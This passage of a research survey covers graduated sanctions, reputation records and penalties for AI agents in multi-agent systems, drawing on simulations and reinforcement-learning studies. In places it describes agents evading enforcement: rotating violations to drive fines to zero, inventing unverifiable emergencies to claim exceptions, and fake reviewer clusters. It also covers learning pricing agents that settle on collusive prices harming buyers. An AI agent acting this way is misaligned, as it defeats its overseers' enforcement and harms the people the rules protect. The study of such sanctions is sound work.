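Larger firms also have more accidental violations. If each agent accidentally commits a violation in 0.1% of rounds, a firm with 1,000 agents has one violation per round on average, while a firm with ten agents has one every 100 rounds. A firm's record should therefore measure a rate, as in Rubinstein's theorem, or large firms will reach the top penalty through accidents alone.

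Keeping a record for each model version would spread the blame further. If one firm instructs its marketing agent to invent endorsements, the violation would also count against every other firm using the same model. Those firms can't repair a model they rent, so its record is a poor basis for fines, though it can help a platform decide what to test.

If updating an agent cleared its record, a firm could erase past violations with a trivial update. Keeping the record with the firm prevents this. To avoid sanctioning a repaired agent for faults it no longer has, the platform can stop counting violations from a particular fault once tests show that the fault is gone.

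Conversely, an agent's name can stay the same while the software behind it changes. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this among the threats to agent identity, along with owners who deny responsibility for their agents. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing reputation methods assume stable identities and don't directly address replaced code.

Arbel and colleagues propose attaching the record to a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identified people own and AI agents run. The company holds its own money, and each official action carries its digital signature. The agents in charge can give others limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100, and investigators can trace an action back through these permissions. The company and its record remain when copies or model versions are replaced. Fines matter to the agents in charge because they need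 the company's money for computing power.

Owners would usually risk only what they invested, so a fine larger than the company's assets would have little extra effect. They could also start another company after a ban. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage people from creating many such companies, so the scheme also depends on how much it costs to start one.

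### Identifiers for AI agents in 2026

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It gives each agent a public number to which clients can attach ratings, but doesn't establish who is behind the agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined its use on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

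| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents at once, and 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of all agents there. Posting a rating typically cost between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents. Owners can transfer a registration, so a firm with a bad record could buy an agent with a good one. Graduated sanctions that relied on these registrations alone would seldom get past the first step.

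*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when several agents share an owner. This would support a record for each firm, but it excludes operators who can't or won't identify themselves. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, no current standard guarantees that AI agents can be counted as distinct. It suggests model fingerprints, statements by operators or deposits as possible foundations for such a guarantee.

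*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system that doesn't need to count agents. Honest agents limit how much they entrust to others, and a cluster of fake accounts can't increase the total that honest agents entrust to it by adding more accounts. This limits the damage from fakes, but an honest newcomer still has to find someone willing to trust it.

### Sanctions that deter and sanctions that contain

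An agent can have a perfect identifier and still not remember its sanctions. For agents without memory, Johnson's graduated sanctions, from warning to ban, have to rely on containment, which limits the harm the agents do without changing how they behave.

The steps differ in how much harm they directly prevent. A warning prevents none, so it has no effect on an agent without a memory whose operator ignores messages. A rate limit that cuts an agent from 100 contributions a day to ten prevents 90% of the harm, even if the agent never learns of the limit. Losing the right to review stops an agent's bad reviews but not its bad contributions, while a ban stops both.

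For this reason, the platform in Johnson's design enforces sanctions through access controls rather than relying on agents to restrain themselves. Agents and operators can look up their status, and ignorance of it is no defence. At the higher steps, the platform notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent. If nobody repairs a malfunctioning agent before its quarantine ends, the agent moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. A platform could also put the record into a language model's prompt at the start of each session, so that an agent without a memory could respond to it.

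Easily created accounts also weaken containment, because a rate-limited agent can return under a new name at full speed. New accounts in Johnson's protocol therefore start with the lowest voting weight, no right to review and extra checks on their contributions. These restrictions are a form of dues that limits what each account can do but not how many accounts there are. Johnson acknowledges that an attacker with enough accounts could outweigh trusted members.

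Johnson's simulation did not test the ladder of sanctions, because no agent collected enough violations to reach the first step. The simulation had 100 agents and ran 30 times for each of two scenarios, with 500 rounds per run. Removing the sanctions left the results unchanged. Johnson suggests that the voting system may already have reduced the influence of misbehaving agents, or that the thresholds were too lenient.

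### When old violations stop counting

Johnson's ladder counts violations within a window of 50 rounds, so an agent that spaces its violations further apart would never reach its heavier sanctions. The length of the window and how hard it is to open a new account have to be set together, because few offenders will wait a year for their record to clear if they can open a new account in a minute.

Reputation fades differently in the protocol. An agent's score is its count of good outcomes divided by its count of all outcomes. While the agent is inactive, both counts shrink by about 1% per round, so the score stays the same but rests on less evidence. This makes a bad score easier to raise after a period of inactivity. For an agent with 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones, five more good outcomes would raise the score from 0.2 to 0.47 immediately, but to 0.66 after 100 idle rounds. Because idle time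 is no evidence of better conduct, a platform could let violations fade only as the agent completes compliant work.

Blockchain registries make it harder for old entries to expire. In ERC-8004, a client can revoke a rating, but Xiong and colleagues note that the registry only flags the entry without deleting it. Each marketplace therefore has to decide how long old entries count.

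## Fines and exclusion in simulated agent societies

Johnson's simulated agents never triggered the graduated sanctions. In other simulations, programmed agents break rules often, so researchers can vary the sanctions and compare the results. How the agents respond to a sanction is also programmed, which limits what researchers can prove about other agents from these experiments.

### How long to exclude a defector

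Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*, simulated 90 agents climbing out of a 60-level pit. On each level the group must defeat an enemy. An agent can fight, defend or cower, and one that cowers recovers some strength while the others take the damage. After each victory the group shares out weapons, shields and potions. If an agent cowered when the group's rules required it to fight or defend, an elected chair can exclude it from the loot for a number of levels.

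Exclusion also harms the group. An agent without a weapon or shield is less useful in later fights, and the enemies become almost three times as strong between the first level and the last. Blackledge and colleagues compared three schemes, with 30 runs for each setting, and measured the average level that the group reached:

| Scheme | Length of exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same for every defection | Best at 4 levels; at 7 or more, about as bad as no exclusion |
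| Adjusted for health | One level longer for unusually healthy agents, one shorter for unusually weak ones | Best with a starting length of about 4; worse above 6 |
| Graduated | One level longer with each defection, up to a maximum | Improved up to a maximum of 5, then stayed level |

At the best exclusion length, all three schemes worked equally well. Graduated sanctions protected a group that would otherwise choose too long an exclusion, but they gave no protection against exclusions that were too short, where the health-based scheme did best. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which says that graduated sanctions outperform the alternatives.

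Even this protection partly reflects how the experiment defines the length of an exclusion. With the length set to 10, the fixed scheme excludes a first-time defector for ten levels. Under the graduated scheme, only the tenth exclusion would last that long, and an agent would first have to sit out 45 of the 60 levels. Blackledge and colleagues explain that agents never reached the longer exclusions, so raising the maximum from 5 to 10 made no difference. A fairer comparison would match the schemes by the total time agents spent excluded.

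The experiment is also mainly about containment. Exclusion helped because weapons went to agents that used them. Blackledge and colleagues mention only as a possibility that graduated exclusion also made agents more willing to fight.

In a second version, a newly elected chair cancelled the previous chair's exclusions. Long fixed exclusions then did less harm, because an exclusion of seven levels might end after three. Under the graduated scheme, cancelling exclusions made little difference.

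### Fines that follow the number of violations

A designer who does not know the right penalty can let software search for it while the system runs. *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2009), an early example, simulates 10,000 agents that sign contracts and then fulfil or violate their obligations. The fine for each obligation starts at zero. After each step, it rises by 0.1 if violations of that obligation exceed a tolerated number, and otherwise falls by 0.01. The tolerated number is at most 10% of all agents, and lower if few agents faced the obligation.

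The fine depends on what the whole population does. A first offender pays as much as a repeat offender, so the scheme is not strictly graduated.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira wanted fines to stay low because heavy fines discourage agents from signing contracts at all. Each agent has a risk tolerance *R* and a social awareness *S*, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the simplest contract, fulfilling the obligation costs 10. An agent signs if the fine is at most 10*R*/(1 − *R*), and it fulfils the contract if 10 minus the fine is at most 10*S*/(1 − *S*). With a fine of 8, for example, it signs if *R* is at least 4/9 and complies if *S* is at least 1/6. These rules imply:

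| Fine | Agents that sign | Signers that violate | Agents that sign and comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| 8 | 56% | 17% | 46% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A fine of 10 ends all violations, but it also drives away half of the agents, so no more contracts are honoured than with no fine. The only benefit to the partners of those who leave is that nobody breaks a contract with them. An enforcer that counted only violations would miss this overdeterrence.

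In the simulation, fines settled near the lowest level that kept violations within the tolerated number. Some fines also became unnecessary. In one two-party contract, agents at first violated the opening obligation because they expected their partner to violate the next one, but that obligation no longer needed a fine once the fines on later obligations were high enough. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira assumed that the platform detects every violation at no cost, and they did not measure how much better an adjustable fine works than a well-chosen fixed one.

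Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, did compare fixed and adjustable penalties. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator pays 5 instead of 3, so a penalty above 2 removes the gain. The adjustable penalty rises by 0.1 when there are too many defectors and their number has not fallen, and otherwise falls by 0.1. In half of the comparisons, agents that recognised the norm also told the defector that it had broken one:

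| | Penalties per round | Average size | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone, fixed | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
| Penalty alone, adjustable | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| Penalty with message, fixed | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| Penalty with message, adjustable | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

Adjustment reduced the total by 55% without the message and by 46% with it. Without the message, the whole reduction came from imposing fewer penalties, since the average penalty was slightly heavier than the fixed one. Villatoro and colleagues trace this to a cycle. As cooperation spread, the penalty fell until defection became profitable again, and defectors then increased until the penalty had risen enough to stop them. A platform that lowers its fines whenever violations are rare could cause the same cycle.

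Adding the message to a fixed penalty saved even more, 67%. When 100 new defectors joined, cooperation collapsed under adjustable penalties alone, but with the message it survived up to 200. However, when an agent judges how important the norm is, the program gives a penalty with a message three times the weight of a plain penalty. Villatoro and colleagues based their weights on experiments with people, so the advantage of the message may not carry over to agents that only maximise their reward.

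### Penalties that follow each agent's record

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, adjusted the penalty for each agent separately. Every agent remembers its recent interactions with others and calculates the penalty for a defector as

penalty = unit × number of defections × share of interactions that were defections.

This is a graduated sanction with a built-in way back, because compliance lowers the share and old defections eventually drop out of memory. With a unit of 9, the formula gives:

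| Defections remembered | Interactions remembered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 45 |
| 6 | 6 | 54 |

Mahmoud and colleagues tested punishment among 1,000 simulated agents in a network where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. A defection raises the defector's payoff by 3 and lowers each other agent's by 1, and punishing lowers the punisher's by 2. As in a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, agents also punish neighbours that fail to punish a defector. Agents change how often they defect and punish according to which choices have improved their payoffs, so they are partly learners, although a designer wrote the rule they use to adjust.

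A fixed penalty of 9 already brought defection close to zero, so the graduated penalty could do little to improve compliance. But it did make agents more likely to punish, with a final probability of 0.7 to 0.9, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 under the fixed penalty. This matters because a norm is fragile if violators often go unpunished.

The graduated penalty also worked with a unit of 1, whereas a fixed penalty of 1 failed. The graduated penalty keeps growing with repeated defection until the agent no longer benefits from defecting. Blackledge and colleagues found the same kind of protection, but here it is against a penalty that is too low.

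The highest penalty for a defector was 54 with a unit of 9 and about 12 with a unit of 1. If these agents defected at every opportunity, the peaks correspond to six defections in a row with the larger unit and twelve with the smaller, so starting with a lower penalty allowed more defections. Penalties for failing to punish rose even further, to 180 with a unit of 9, which is twenty times the fixed penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that their scheme needs less punishment overall because the peaks are brief, but they support this with penalties between selected pairs of agents and give no total for the population.

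### Revising sanctions when compliance is not the goal

Under these schemes, every violation counts as a failure. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) instead describes adjusting sanctions to improve traffic, meaning shorter trips and fewer stationary cars, because full compliance with a badly chosen norm can make matters worse. The researchers simulated 40 or 80 cars on a ring road with a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars.

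The software records which norms the cars obey and whether traffic meets the two aims. It uses these records to estimate how the chance of meeting the aims depends on obedience to each norm, and then raises or lowers the sanctions. If traffic flows better when cars break a norm, the sanction for breaking it can fall to zero.

Each norm could carry a sanction of 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the sanctions could differ between two traffic conditions, so there were 256 possible combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 12 tests with different norms and drivers, and compared six methods of choosing the next combination to try. Their most reliable method estimates how much the violation rate of each norm has to change, taking all norms into account together. The table compares it, in five of the tests, with the average expected from trying combinations in random order:

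| Combinations that met the target | Revisions needed, most reliable method | Revisions needed, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 96 of 256 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 84 of 256 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 18 of 256 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 of 256 | 8.0 | 50 |
| 3 of 256 | 12.2 | 63 |

The method saves a lot of time when good combinations are rare but almost none when they are common. Dell'Anna and colleagues overstate its advantage in the hardest test by saying that a random search would explore 98.8% of the combinations on average. The correct figure is about 25%, because a random search can stop at the first of the three good combinations. Each of the 12 revisions would also mean a period of poor traffic on a real road.

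The method relies on knowing what drivers would pay to break a norm. In one population, a sanction of 1 leaves up to 84% of drivers willing to violate the norm, a sanction of 2 leaves 75%, and a sanction of 3 leaves none. A platform seldom has this information about agents that other firms built and would have to estimate it from the agents' past violations.

### Responses written into the program

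In a simulation of this kind, a sanction of 3 stops every driver only because the programmers decided that no driver would pay more than 2. The simulation can still show what happens when many such agents interact. Exclusion may weaken the whole group, for example, or penalties may rise and fall in cycles. Both effects follow from the agents' rules, but a designer could easily overlook them. Simulations are therefore better for finding flaws in a scheme than for predicting how well it will deter real agents.

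Simulations can miss some flaws because the simulated agents do not look for them. Under Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule, the fine falls whenever violations stay within the tolerated number. A firm that runs many agents could have them take turns violating, keep the total just below that number and wait for the fine to reach zero. The simulated agents never try this because they compare the outcomes of a single contract and do not consider how their choices affect future fines.

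Johnson points out that graduated sanctions might deter agents whose operators understand the rules, even if no agent is ever sanctioned. A simulation shows this effect only if the programmer has given the agents foresight. Johnson also did not test the case where graduated sanctions might matter most, in which an agent builds up a good reputation and then turns malicious.

*Gavel* (De Lima, Nardin and Sichman, 2019) let agents choose between imposing material penalties on a defector and damaging its reputation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reran a classic model of punishment with language-model agents. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Algithami, 2025), software traces harmful events to the trained agents most responsible for them, then changes those agents' rewards or corrects their behaviour directly. Across 324 settings, the system reduced compromised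 interactions by a median of 11.9% compared with trained agents without it, with almost no change in overall welfare. Algithami describes the incentives as graded, but this comparison does not separate the effect of grading from the effect of intervening at all.

### Sorting violations by motive

Adjusting a penalty by trial and error ignores why an agent broke the rule. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose to establish the motive first and then choose the response:

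| Violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that promote breast self-examination | Sanction, and consider changing the rule |
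| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | Sanction, and review the size of the sanction but not the rule |
| Unintentional violation | An agent did not know the rule | Usually a milder response, and clearer information |

The platform first checks whether the agent offers a valid justification that its policy accepts. If not, it looks for a valid excuse, such as ignorance of the rule. To count as civil disobedience, a violation must be public, and the agent must explain it, declare it a protest and accept the sanction. To count as trolling, a violation must have no reason behind it, and the agent must show signs of provocation and of wanting the sanction. Any other violation counts as direct disobedience and receives the ordinary sanction.

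Waiving sanctions could also help the driver in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model who is on the way to hospital. If a platform can verify the emergency, it can waive the fine for that driver and still keep it high enough to stop thrill-seekers.

Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they assume that the platform makes no mistakes and that agents cannot appeal. Checking the reasons is probably the weakest step. At a minimum, a reason has to be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not contradict reliable evidence. An agent could meet these conditions by inventing an emergency that leaves no trace. A platform would have a better chance of noticing this if it also recorded how often each agent claims an exception, because a taxi that reports a medical emergency on every tenth trip would stand out.

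## Graded penalties for agents that learn by reinforcement

Unlike the simulated traders and drivers, which knew each fine before they acted, a reinforcement learner discovers a fine only by incurring it. The penalty lowers the reward for an action the agent has tried, and the agent then lowers its estimate of that action's value. A penalty, however heavy, does not deter the agent from an action it has never tried.

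Most of the experiments below use Q-learning or its neural-network version, the deep Q-network. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After acting, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimated value of the next situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but picks at random in a small share of rounds.

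Suppose a violation gains 2 and compliance gains 0, each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, and the agent chooses at random in 1% of rounds. Leave later rewards aside. The two schemes in the table cost a violator 3 per violation on average, so by Becker's reasoning they deter equally well:

| | Penalty 12, detection 25% | Penalty 300, detection 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations up to the first penalty, on average | 4 | 100 |
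| Estimated value of a violation just after it | About −0.5 | −28 |
| Unpunished random tries before violations look profitable again | 3 | 26 |
| Rounds needed for that many tries, on average | 600 | 5,200 |

Under the rare, heavy penalty, 25 times as many violations occur before the penalty has any effect. Once penalized, the agent avoids the action for thousands of rounds. This is useful if the penalty was deserved, but a wrongful penalty of 300 for a permitted action would deter the agent for just as long. Many programs also reduce random exploration to zero during training, after which the agent never learns that the action was harmless. Programs that average many experiences before each update react less to a single penalty.

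### Penalties that land on the wrong action

A penalty also has to lower the agent's estimate of the action that incurred it. Alqithami proves that a supervisor can keep harmful events below a chosen ceiling if the size of the penalty times the number of steps it lasts exceeds the largest possible gain from a violation. For a gain of 8, either a single fine of 9 or a fine of 1 in each of nine steps would meet this condition. But for a learner that gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the nine small fines add up to only 6.1, which is less than the gain. Eight of them also arrive while the agent is doing something else, possibly something permitted. Alqithami adds that larger penalties risk over-penalising honest agents whose behaviour is noisy.

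Research on training robots shows that the choice of which actions to penalise can affect how well they learn. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a vision-language model picks the point in a failed attempt after which the training stops penalising the robot's actions. On a hammering task, robots trained this way succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 78% when all penalties were scaled down to the same total weight and 72% when penalties stopped at random points. On a handover task, the figures were 44%, 41% and 41%. Scaled-down penalties did better than full ones on both tasks. These robots were penalised for failing at a task rather than breaking a norm, but a learner processes a penalty the same way in both cases.

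If an agent can't tell which part of its behaviour drew the penalty, it may learn to do nothing. Suppose a task is worth 10 by a shortcut that breaks a norm and 8 by a longer, permitted route. The agent does not yet distinguish the routes and takes the shortcut in 60% of its attempts. With a penalty of *s* for the shortcut, an attempt is worth on average

0.6(10 − *s*) + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 − 0.6*s*.

Any penalty above 2 makes the permitted route the better one. But above about 15.3, an attempt is worth less than waiting, so the agent stops trying before it has learned which route is allowed.

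*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with penalties mostly stopped completing their tasks. The agents moved through small grid worlds, such as a café or a clothing shop, each with a hidden and arbitrary norm that the shortest path to the goal always broke. With a penalty of 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision, task success fell from 100% to 10.7%, and the agents often just waited. The share of runs that were both complete and free of violations rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. Most of the runs that still succeeded were therefore free of violations, so the penalty had taught some compliance, but it had also stopped nearly all the useful work. The collision penalty gave the agents a further reason to stand still.

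This overdeterrence is a stronger argument for low penalties early in training than for graduated ones. In the shortcut example, the highest safe penalty rises from 15.3 to 82 once the agent takes the shortcut in only 10% of its attempts, so a designer could raise the penalty as the agent improves. A graduated penalty rises with the number of violations, so it is heaviest for the agent that has learned least. If it starts at 4 and doubles with each violation, it passes 15.3 at the third, long before most learners would have learned to tell the routes apart.

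### Penalties that are too weak

Low penalties carry a separate risk when punishing another agent lowers the punisher's own payoff. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Defecting gained an agent 0.1 per neighbour. Cooperators automatically punished their defecting neighbours with a probability of 20%, and lost some payoff each time they did.

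Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When punishing only slightly reduced the punisher's payoff, cooperation rose smoothly with the size of the penalty. When each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, penalties up to 0.62 reduced cooperation to almost zero, while a penalty of 0.63 raised it to a high level. The weaker penalties made cooperating less rewarding without making defection unattractive.

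The payoffs help to explain the jump. An agent gains 0.4 in total by defecting against four neighbours. If all four cooperate, its expected loss from punishment is 0.8 times the penalty, so a penalty above 0.5 removes the gain. If only two cooperate, the penalty has to exceed 1.4, because there are fewer punishers and a defector also avoids the loss it would take from punishing the other two. A penalty of 0.63 can therefore protect a cluster of cooperators but gives an isolated agent no immediate reason to cooperate. Zhao and colleagues saw such clusters form and spread. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on where the group started.

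A graduated scheme that starts with weak penalties could therefore do harm before the penalties become strong enough to work, much as moderate punishment left people worse off in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment. A platform that automatically collects fines avoids this problem because cooperating agents don't pay for enforcement.

### Time-out beams and learned norms

The first experiments with deep reinforcement learners and sanctions used flat penalties. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) let twelve agents collect apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Each agent could fire a "time-out beam" that removed another from the game for 25 steps. The removed agent could not collect apples during that time, but it received no fine.

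At first the agents gained nothing from the beam and learned not to use it. After about 900 rounds they were so good at collecting apples that they stripped the orchard bare. From about round 1,500 they used the beam more and more, and the apples recovered. The agents were removing rivals to get at the apples themselves, not enforcing a rule against overharvesting, and the orchard recovered because fewer agents were harvesting at any time. When only one agent had the beam, it took over a territory and kept the others out.

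A sanction needs some shared idea of what counts as a violation. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gave each agent a classifier, a network that predicts from past sanctions whether the group would disapprove of another agent's behavior. Agents received a small extra reward for punishing in line with this prediction and a penalty for punishing against it. In two games that required agents to agree on one kind of work, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more. They punished at least as often as groups without it, so the gain came from better-targeted punishment. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred.

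The penalty in these games had two stages. A first hit froze an agent for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the agent for 25 steps and deducted 10 points. The mark faded after 50 steps without a hit. The penalty was therefore graduated, but it was based on hits, which agents also used to compete for berries. Vinitsky and colleagues did not compare it with a flat penalty. Some environments go straight to exclusion. In the Territory game of *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test environments, two hits remove a player permanently.

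The classifier worked only if the researchers stopped training it after a while. If training continued, earnings rose early and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once agents stop committing a violation, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops classifying it as a violation, so the behaviour returns. A platform that keeps retraining its detector on recent violations could have the same problem, so it should keep old cases in the training data.

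Agents also have to learn to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared direct punishment, where an agent punishes its own partner, with third-party punishment, where an outsider does so. Each time one of their five agents punished another, it lost 10 in reward and its target lost 3. No group learned to punish or cooperate when punishing a defector earned back 7, but every group did when it earned back 12, a net gain of 2. A good reputation could attract better partners, but this was not enough to offset the net loss when punishing earned back only 7.

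Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but direct punishment left groups with higher rewards. Agents that punished their own partners often punished cooperators at first. Later they learned to punish only defectors and had less and less reason to punish. Groups with third-party punishment never completely stopped punishing cooperators, probably because cooperation spread before they had seen enough defectors to learn the difference. The study shows that targeting and incentives matter, but it doesn't test whether graded penalties help, because all penalties were the same size.

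### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size of the fine to the harm. Each agent first trains a scoring network to predict which actions by another agent would most reduce the first agent's reward. The network assigns a probability to every action the other agent could take, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions. An extra term in the training rewards spreading the probability over several actions. The network then stays fixed while the agents learn to play.

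If the other agent's action has a probability above the average for all available actions, the method counts it as a defection. The fine is then

fine = δ × (probability of the chosen action) / (highest probability of any action),

where δ is the maximum fine that one punisher can impose. The punisher pays a cost *c*, scaled in the same way. Suppose the network gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.25, so the worst action brings the full fine, the next worst 75% of it, and the other two nothing.

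Tang and colleagues checked the scores in a public goods game with partial contributions. The network set the fine at 100% for contributing nothing, 79% for contributing 0.1, 70% for contributing 0.2, and zero for contributing the full 1. Fines proportional to the harm done to the other players would have been 100%, 90% and 80% for the first three, so the network ranked the actions correctly but set slightly low fines for partial contributions.

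The scores are less proportional from one situation to another. If training fully optimises the network, the probability it gives an action is proportional to exp(*h*/β), where *h* is the harm the action does and β is the weight of the term that spreads probability across actions. The fine then depends on how far an action falls short of the worst one available. With β = 0.3 and four actions that do harm of 10, 9.7, 0 and 0, the second action brings only 37% of the full fine. If the harms are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, the first action brings the full fine, because nothing worse is possible. Each agent also measures harm by its own reward, so it would fine a rival for fairly outcompeting it. The score would need a common scale and a norm that separates harm from fair competition before a platform could use it.

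The second part of the method decides how often to punish. It divides time into windows and counts a window as ineffective if the other agent's defections remained frequent and did not clearly decrease. The probability of punishing a defection is

*p* = 1 − (ineffective windows) / (all earlier windows counted).

If punishment was ineffective in six of ten windows, the agent punishes 40% of defections in the next window. Against an opponent that always defects, the probability of punishment falls towards zero, which saves the punisher money.

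The method gives up on persistent offenders, which is the reverse of graduation. The paper's overview describes graduated punishment ("the more frequent the defections, the harsher the punishment"), but its formulas contain no such effect. Giving up makes sense against a fixed program that can't change, but an opponent that can plan could exploit it. For example, a firm could train its agent to ignore the fines until the other agents stop imposing them.

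### The fine needed in a public goods game

Tang and colleagues calculate how large the fine must be when five agents each decide whether to put 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by 3 and divides equally. A contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to the contributor, for a loss of 0.4. Each of the other four agents fines an agent that doesn't contribute, and each fine lowers its reward by δ. Training therefore pushes an agent towards contributing if

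0.6 − 1 + 4δ = 4δ − 0.4 > 0,

which means that δ must exceed 0.1. The cost of punishing others is the same whether or not the agent contributes, so it drops out of the calculation.

In the experiments, agents needed fines two to three times the calculated minimum to cooperate fully. At δ = 0.3 or above, they did so for every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4 per punishment. At δ = 0.2, they did so only if the cost was 0.4 or lower. The four fines together had to total 0.8 to 1.2 to outweigh a gain of 0.4. Tang and colleagues call these results highly consistent with the theory, but the fines had to be well above the calculated minimum, and the cost of punishing did affect cooperation. Fines set just above the deterrence condition may therefore not work on agents that learn.

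### Four games and a missing comparison

Tang and colleagues then tested the method in four games played on small maps. They chose fines that would offset the gain from defecting, and set the punisher's cost equal to the fine:

| Game | Agents | Temptation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | A coin of the partner's colour gives 1 but costs the partner 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing snow gives everyone 6 but costs the one who clears it 4 | 2.1 |
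| Stag Hunt | 4 | One agent can catch a hare worth 1, but a stag worth 10 takes two | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | A forbidden berry gives 4 instead of 3 but permanently lowers the value of other berries to 1 | 0.7 |

They compared the new method with seven other training methods. Four were general methods with a punishing action added, and the other three were designed around punishment, including the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues. The new method learned fastest and did best overall. The next best method, which lets agents share rewards, did well in the first three games but worse than ordinary independent learners in Foraging. Methods that rewarded agents for punishing tended to distract them from the game. In the Coin Game, both agents with the classifier ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

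The comparison favours the new method in one respect. Its agents always punish according to the formula, so they cannot learn to leave punishing to others, whereas agents under several of the other methods have to learn to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did not learn to do so unless punishing brought them a net gain.

To find out which parts mattered, Tang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the total reward from each game, leaving out fines and costs:

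| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.960 | 439.283 |
| Untrained, random scoring network | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
| Punishes every defection | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

Cooperation collapsed when a random network replaced the trained one. In Stag Hunt, any agent can catch a hare alone, so a total of 0.014 means that the agents hardly hunted at all. Badly aimed fines had apparently taught them to do nothing, as heavy fines did in *NormGym*.

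Punishing every defection instead of adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference, because once all agents have learned to cooperate, there are few defections left to punish. In separate tests with fixed programs, Tang and colleagues showed that adapting the probability preserves more of the punisher's payoff only against opponents that don't respond to punishment.

The table has no version that detects defections with the trained network but fines them all equally. The network both identifies defections and sets the fines, so removing it can't show whether proportional fines contributed anything. The standard games also have few degrees of defection. Tang and colleagues built two games with several degrees, but used them to report the scores rather than to compare outcomes under proportional and flat fines.

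Coopetition-Gym's *GraduatedSanction-v0*, a 2026 software environment, could be used to test whether proportional punishment outperforms binary punishment. Its documentation lists this as a question to study but reports no answer. In the environment, six learners share a resource and respond more strongly to repeated defection. The default settings would make a poor test of proportionality. The response follows the function tanh(0.8*x*), where *x* is the size of the defection, and reaches 92% of its maximum at *x* = 2. Agents can contribute anything from 0 to 100. If *x* is in the same units, nearly every noticeable shortfall brings almost the full sanction, so a researcher would first have to make the curve less steep.

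### Punishments that pricing agents seem to learn

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the penalties. Studies of pricing agents can show what learners settle on by themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent saw only the previous prices. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, and most pairs ended up charging well above the competitive price. The "norm" in this market is to keep prices high, which harms buyers.

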